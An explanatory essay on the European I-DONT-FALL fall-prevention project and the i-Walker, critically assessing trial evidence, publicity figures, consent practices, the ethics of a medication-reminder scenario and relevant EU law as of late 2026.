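I-DONT-FALL, a European project that ran from April 2012 to September 2015, combined the i-Walker with fall sensors and computer exercises. Cortés García, Martínez Velasco and colleagues, in *AI based fall management services*, wanted to connect services for "the independent and autonomous living of the elderly". (Cortés García is Cortés's full surname.)

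In *Reducing Fall Risk with Combined Motor and Cognitive Training in Elderly Fallers*, Barban, Annicchiarico, Cortés and colleagues (2017) analysed 481 people with an average age of about 75. All had fallen in the previous year or scored 20 or less on the Tinetti scale. Centres in Italy, Greece, Spain and Serbia gave them 24 one-hour sessions over three months. One group did balance and walking exercises with the i-Walker, a second did attention and planning exercises on a touch screen, and a third did half of each. The control group typed names, addresses and telephone numbers into the same computer.

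Fear of falling decreased slightly more in the two groups that used the i-Walker than in the other two (p = 0.009). On a questionnaire scored from 16 to 64, the average fell from 32.0 to 29.7 with mixed training and from 30.0 to 28.6 with the i-Walker alone. Three months later these scores had risen to 30.7 and 29.5, while the control group's had fallen from 31.3 to 30.3. Balance and gait improved in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. Barban and colleagues suggest that simply looking after people may have helped.

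Even the small effect on fear may not be due to the walker, because the groups without it did no physical exercise. Barban and colleagues call their trial double-blind, but PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, scores it 7 out of 10 and lists neither participants nor therapists as blind to the treatment. People who know they have been exercising may answer questions about their fear differently.

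The project's publicity was much bolder, with CORDIS's *High tech help for elderly to prevent falls* describing an "impressive" 43% reduction in falls. The figure comes from *Medical and Scientific Evaluation Final Version* (2015), in which Barban and Annicchiarico compared falls in the year before enrolment with falls in the nine months after it. They combined all four groups, including the one that typed telephone numbers, and do not mention adjusting for the shorter period. At a constant rate, people would have 25% fewer falls in nine months than in twelve, so the rate itself fell by about 24%. Many participants had also qualified because of a recent fall, and people selected after a bad year tend to have a better year next, with or without treatment.

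Barban and Annicchiarico also divided the 423 people who finished into those at low and high risk of falling. The 167 at low risk improved most with mixed training. The 256 at high risk showed only a general improvement, whichever group they were in, so the i-Walker had no detectable extra benefit for them.

### Very old users and private homes

*Final Report on the I-DON'T-FALL Pilot Operations* (Neglia, 2015) collected the centres' experiences. In Madrid, where almost all the participants were over 80, participants complained about the length of the physical training, and staff reported that participants could not handle the i-Walker well. This is also a safety concern, since Cavaglià, Sierra and colleagues warn that smart walkers usually increase the risk of falls when people use them improperly. A Greek home-care agency found that hour-long sessions often tired people and that some homes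 lacked space for the exercises. Other centres were more positive. Staff in Kifissia, near Athens, thought that most people's mood improved after sessions.

The equipment also caused problems. *Report on Pilot Incidents and Service Tuning Final Version* (Neglia, 2015) lists 88 requests for technical help. Many were about logins and lost data, but one, from October 2013, was about the i-Walker's brakes failing. The centres had not yet begun formal operations, and UPC closed the request within two days. Neglia does not record whether anyone was using the walker at the time. Ethics committees took longer to approve the study because equipment lacked the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

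Barban and colleagues report that all participants gave written consent, but Neglia reports that 73 of 500 dropped out. He attributes a few of these losses to poor information. In rare cases staff had explained only roughly what the project offered and expected, and some patients did not know how long it would last. A signature is weak evidence of informed consent if the person does not know how much time she is agreeing to give. In Kifissia, some people who wanted cognitive training complained when they were assigned physical training, or the reverse. A randomised trial cannot let people choose their training, but staff can make sure they understand this before they sign. The hospital in Granollers, near Barcelona, offered its control group additional training after their three months of typing, which seems fair.

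A smaller part of the project monitored 19 people at home for falls. Barban and Annicchiarico report that the system detected all three falls that occurred while it was on and raised 12 false alarms. They calculate a sensitivity of 100%, but three falls are far too few to support that figure. Most of the falls while the system was off occurred in the bathroom and at night.

### The walker as a measuring instrument

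The i-Walker also records how people walk. In an annex to Barban and Annicchiarico's report, Cortés, Cristian Barrué and Javier Béjar tested whether this data could identify people at high risk of falling. They had data on 77 participants with an average age of 82.5, of whom 66 were at high risk. Their model was right 89% of the time on average for people whose data they had held back, compared with 86% for a rule that called everyone high-risk. Because "high risk" was based on past falls and Tinetti scores, the test did not show that the walker could predict future falls.

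In the 2019 study *Spatio-Temporal Gait Analysis Based on Human-Smart Rollator Interaction*, Atia Cortés, Martínez and Béjar used the walker only to take measurements, not to assist the people using it. Ulises Cortés was not an author. A person walking with a rollator pushes harder with each hand in turn. The software subtracts the left hand's push from the right's, treats each peak in the result as a stride, and uses these peaks to calculate the length, duration and regularity of strides.

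The first group came from I-DONT-FALL (average age 82.7) and a care centre in Madrid (average age 87.6). The second was 41 residents and workers, aged 22 to 94, at a care centre in Barcelona. The first group walked 10 metres and the second walked for three minutes, so differences between them may reflect the length of the test as well as age or health. In the first group, people at higher risk of falling took shorter strides with less regular timing. Fast walkers at low risk often drifted further from a straight line, perhaps because they pushed harder, so drifting alone is a poor indicator of fall risk.

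Atia Cortés and colleagues noticed that people who had never used a rollator walked differently when they tried one, so the measurements partly reflect their unfamiliarity with the device. They suggested using video to check the method. They also excluded people with dementia, so the method remains untested on a group in which falls are a serious concern. If it proves reliable, it could alert a doctor to a decline before someone falls, but using it at home would also turn everyday walking into medical data.

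When I-DONT-FALL ended, UPC was planning modular versions of the i-Walker for rehabilitation, brain injury and elderly care, according to CORDIS. Most potential customers were public institutions, and none had yet invited bids. Clinics had adopted the cognitive training more than any other part of the project, and four were still using it.

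## Dignity, consent and responsibility, 2016 to 2026

By 2016 Cortés was coordinating CAREGIVERSPRO-MMD, a care project built around a website and app for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers. Barrué, Cortés and colleagues (2017), in *CAREGIVERSPRO-MMD*, describe private online communities, symptom and mood questionnaires, educational material, and medication reminders. They report that adherence to treatment barely reaches 50% in this population. They also treat the patient and the relative who lives with them as a single "unit of care", which is awkward when the two disagree.

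In focus groups, people with dementia did not think medication reminders would help, but caregivers and professionals thought they could. The people with dementia also had no interest in games or online questionnaires, and all the groups worried about sharing personal information online. The design kept the reminders, with games planned to measure whether people took their medicine "without burdening the user with questions". People with dementia can be wrong about how much they forget, so the reminders may still be useful. But someone who dislikes being questioned about his pills may object more to a game that collects the answers without his noticing.

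The project's rules for research were more careful. *Ethical approval report* (Gironès, Paulson and colleagues, 2017) sets out plans for an 18-month trial with 602 pairs of patients and caregivers in Spain, Italy, Britain and France. Cortés did not co-write the report. Unlike the i-Walker's stroke trial, this one was open to people with moderate dementia, who could score as low as 10 on the Mini-Mental State Examination. Gironès and colleagues argue that a diagnosis of dementia does not by itself make a person unable to consent. Researchers were to explain the study simply, in speech and in writing, and to check at every testing session that the participant was still able and willing to continue. Caregivers could not override a patient's refusal to join, and participants could leave at any time without giving a reason.

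### Cortés on ethics in 2019 and 2020

Cortés was also coordinating the work on ethics and law in AI4EU, a European project to build a shared AI platform. In *Ethics & AI*, the slides for a talk, Cortés (2019) describes himself as neither a philosopher nor an ethicist. He discusses dignity only briefly. In an example about an organisation that holds someone's data, he asks whether it should "respect X's privacy, protect his dignity and leave him alone". He also lists a principle from the EU's expert group on AI, that humans are not objects "to be scored, herded or manipulated". Neither slide concerns older people or care.

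Cortés, Cortés and Barrué (2019), in *Trustworthy AI. The AI4EU approach*, explain the same group's guidelines, including the requirement that people be able to intervene at any point in a system's life. The three writers complain that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants rights without practical mechanisms to secure them. Garcia-Gasulla, Cortés and colleagues (2020), in *Signs for Ethical AI*, propose one such mechanism, a set of visual signs, modelled on traffic signs, that would show people how an AI system handles their data, what it can do, what it is for and who is behind it. The signs are meant for any AI system open to the public and were not designed for dementia, but a permanent sign could suit someone who forgets explanations.

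None of this settles what a care device should do when its user says no. Cortés's most detailed answer is still a scenario from SHARE-it.

### Alberto and his pills

In their 2010 paper, Cortés and colleagues describe Alberto, an invented user who walks fairly well but feels more confident with an i-Walker. He has a memory impairment and sometimes forgets the pills he takes after breakfast, mid-afternoon and at dinner. Before his daughter leaves home in the morning, she sorts the day's pills into three boxes of different colours and shapes. At ten o'clock an alarm sounds and the walker's screen shows a reminder. The system then prompts Alberto to confirm that he has taken the pills, and texts his caregiver if he does not confirm.

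Cortés and colleagues write that this demands little of the caregiver and lets Alberto "manage his therapy alone". They report that volunteers who acted out the scene found the services useful. The scenario does not cover what happens if Alberto has a reason for leaving the pills in the box.

### Can Alberto refuse?

The man in the scenario can only answer the reminder with yes, though nothing forces him to take the pill. If a medicine makes him dizzy and he decides to skip it, he can either ignore the question, in which case his caregiver receives the same message as if he had forgotten, or confirm a dose he has not taken. A user can override the i-Walker's steering by hand, but the scenario includes no equivalent for the reminder.

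The best defence of the design is that, for someone with Alberto's memory, silence usually does mean forgetting. Pressing a "no" button would not prove that he had thought about it either, since he might press it to stop the noise or because he wrongly believes he has already taken the pills. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, go further and want a robot to determine when it is responsible to dispense medicine that a patient has not requested. They suggest software that weighs the person's character, the action and its consequences to determine what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The e-Tools group had used the same kind of logic for its hospital norms. This logic can represent a refusal, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give it.

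Bariffi (2024), in *Tecnologías basadas en Inteligencia Artificial en el modelo de cuidados*, starts from human rights law, which treats people who need support as active holders of rights rather than passive objects of care, entitled to take part in decisions that affect them. On this view, a system that cannot register Alberto's refusal has a serious defect, even if he rarely refuses.

Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras Genís (2021), in *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics*, help explain how such a defect arises. They reviewed 56 publications on robots that assist people mainly through social interaction, and grouped the 26 ethical issues they found under well-being, care and justice. They observe that the user of a general voice assistant can decide what it is for, while an assistive robot enters a practice that already has its own goals. Developers also commonly see these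 robots mainly as tools for caregivers. The i-Walker mostly gives physical help, but its medication reminder fits this description, because the doctor chose the medicine and the caregiver gets the report.

Pareto Boada and colleagues also warn against treating every ethical problem as a dilemma with two opposed answers. Alberto's screen could offer "taken", "later" and "I don't want this one", and the third could send the caregiver or doctor a different message. Someone would still learn that he had missed an important medicine, and the doctor would also learn about the dizziness, which the present design hides.

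### What did he agree to, and what can he recall?

The scenario does not mention Alberto agreeing to the text messages. Even if he agreed on the day the walker arrived, with his daughter beside him, six months later he may have forgotten the conversation and that the walker sends messages about him. He might still understand the arrangement if somebody explained it again.

*The Ethical Double-Edged Sword* (2025) calls a one-time signature a "legal fiction" for people whose capacity fluctuates. It recommends dynamic consent, in which people use an interactive system to review and change what they share over time, and cites a 2024 study in which most participants managed such options. It also cites people who said they had signed documents "out of desperation" to get care, and asking for their consent repeatedly would not solve that problem. Changing the settings in an app also requires some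 of the abilities that dementia weakens, so Alberto would probably need help from the daughter who receives the messages.

In *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, Deusdad (2024) considers the role of guardians, advance directives (instructions people leave for when they can no longer decide) and non-verbal signs when a person can no longer give clear consent. She notes that indifference to a robot may not mean rejection, but that it casts doubt on whether the person has accepted it. If a person keeps turning a screen away, someone should find out why, regardless of what that person signed earlier.

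The CAREGIVERSPRO-MMD rule of checking research participants' ability and willingness at each session is close to continuing consent. A similar rule would work for Alberto. Every few weeks, someone he trusts could show him the message the walker sends and ask whether he still wants it sent.

Asking so often may upset him by reminding him of his illness, and a refusal on one bad morning could end a service that he chose when his memory was better and has valued for months. An advance directive could protect that earlier choice, but it should not override his objection today if he understands what he is objecting to. If his understanding is in doubt, the right response depends on the medicine, because pausing the messages for a few days does little harm if the pills are vitamins but could do a great deal if they prevent strokes.

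### Does the alert treat him as an adult?

The design is respectful in some ways. Cortés and colleagues describe the reminder as a "suggestion" that invites Alberto to take his pills, and nobody stands over him while he does. A screen might also be less humiliating than a relative who phones three times a day to check on him.

The text message is harder to defend. The system uses it to tell somebody else, possibly Alberto's own child, that he has failed to complete a task, and in the scenario it does not warn him first. Deusdad reports a concern in the literature that robots may infantilise older people, although she finds social and companion robots more questionable than assistive robots that meet a specific need. Respess and colleagues let 11 older adults and nine family carers try a humanoid robot meant for people with mild cognitive impairment. Nearly all of those interviewed thought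 such robots could be valuable companions against loneliness, but many worried about patronising language. This suggests that people can welcome a robot and still object to how it addresses them, though the pilot was small and its robot talked far more than Alberto's walker does.

*The Ethical Double-Edged Sword* makes a stronger criticism of home monitoring. People who know that sensors are monitoring them may change their behaviour to avoid appearing abnormal. Alberto might confirm a dose he has not taken to spare his daughter worry, which would make the system inaccurate as well as intrusive. The preprint concludes that even an accurate fall detector should count as a failed product if it requires pervasive surveillance that violates privacy.

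This standard is too strict if it ignores what happens to people who have no device. Cortés and colleagues point out that older people who lose their mobility are less likely to remain in the community. For example, some drink less because it is hard to reach the toilet, and may eventually have to move somewhere with more help. Without a reminder, Alberto may miss doses and become ill, or his daughter may have to stay at home. He may end up in an institution where staff watch him take every pill. Bariffi regards living independently, with choice and control over one's own life, as a right that technology can help secure. For Alberto, one text message after a missed answer may be a small intrusion compared with having to leave his own home.

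Alberto should decide whether to accept this trade-off, as long as he can. His choice matters more when a health service saves money by monitoring people, because the service then has a reason to make refusal difficult. The health policies behind CAREGIVERSPRO-MMD aim to reduce costs as well as improve older people's lives, according to the trial's entry in ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies. The design could also be gentler at little expense. The screen could repeat the reminder after 15 minutes and warn Alberto that it will message his daughter unless he answers. He could also choose who receives the message.

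### Who answers for a missed dose or a false alarm?

The system records whether Alberto confirms, not whether he takes his pills. He may press the button and then forget to open the box. Or he may take the pills and forget the button, so that his daughter leaves work for nothing. If she telephones and tells him to take his pills, he may take them twice, which can be dangerous.

Cortés holds that an agent's responsibility grows with its intervention. Under this rule, a reminder has little responsibility, since it only makes a noise and sends a text. But once the user's daughter relies on the text, she may stop checking the boxes, and a failure then matters much more even though the software does no more than before. The rule needs to account for how much people depend on a system.

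The 2019 paper on trustworthy AI divides responsibility for building trust among technical experts, lawyers, managers, professionals and users. That list is reasonable, but the paper does not specify which of them must act when a text fails to arrive. Deusdad lists accountability as an ethical issue but does not assign it either. In Alberto's case, a fair division would be relatively simple. The manufacturer should be responsible for making sure the alarm sounds and the message goes out, and the doctor for the prescription and for judging whether this kind of reminder is safe for Alberto. His daughter should be responsible for filling the boxes correctly, if she has agreed to do it. She should not have to be available at all hours just because the system has her number, so the system needs a second contact and a way to tell whether anyone has read the message.

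Families already share such tasks without written rules, and a heavy legal burden might discourage relatives from helping and companies from selling the device. Alberto would then have no reminder. This risk is a reason to keep the arrangement short, but it should still be settled before something goes wrong.

CAREGIVERSPRO-MMD shows that a device's official category also affects who must watch for harm. Italy and Spain classified its trial as observational, while France and Britain classified it as an intervention. In France, a hospital in Rouen therefore had to act as the study's sponsor and monitor adverse events. Gironès and colleagues acknowledge that the partners could not monitor adverse events in the same way in every country.

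### European law at the end of 2026

Under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, information about Alberto's medicines is health data. A company or health service that handles it needs a specific legal ground, such as his explicit consent or the health-care exception, which the GDPR kept from the 1995 directive. If the organisation relies on consent, Alberto must be able to withdraw it as easily as he gave it. The organisation must also tell him clearly what information it collects and who receives it.

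The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A reminder that only follows a timetable may not count as AI under the Act, though the walker's navigation software might. If the walker were a medical device that needed outside assessment, stricter duties would apply to any AI used as one of its safety components, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties are not yet in force. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

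A revised EU directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. If a software fault silenced the alarm on a new walker and Alberto became ill, he could claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. He would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused his illness, which could be difficult because he cannot remember whether he took his pills.
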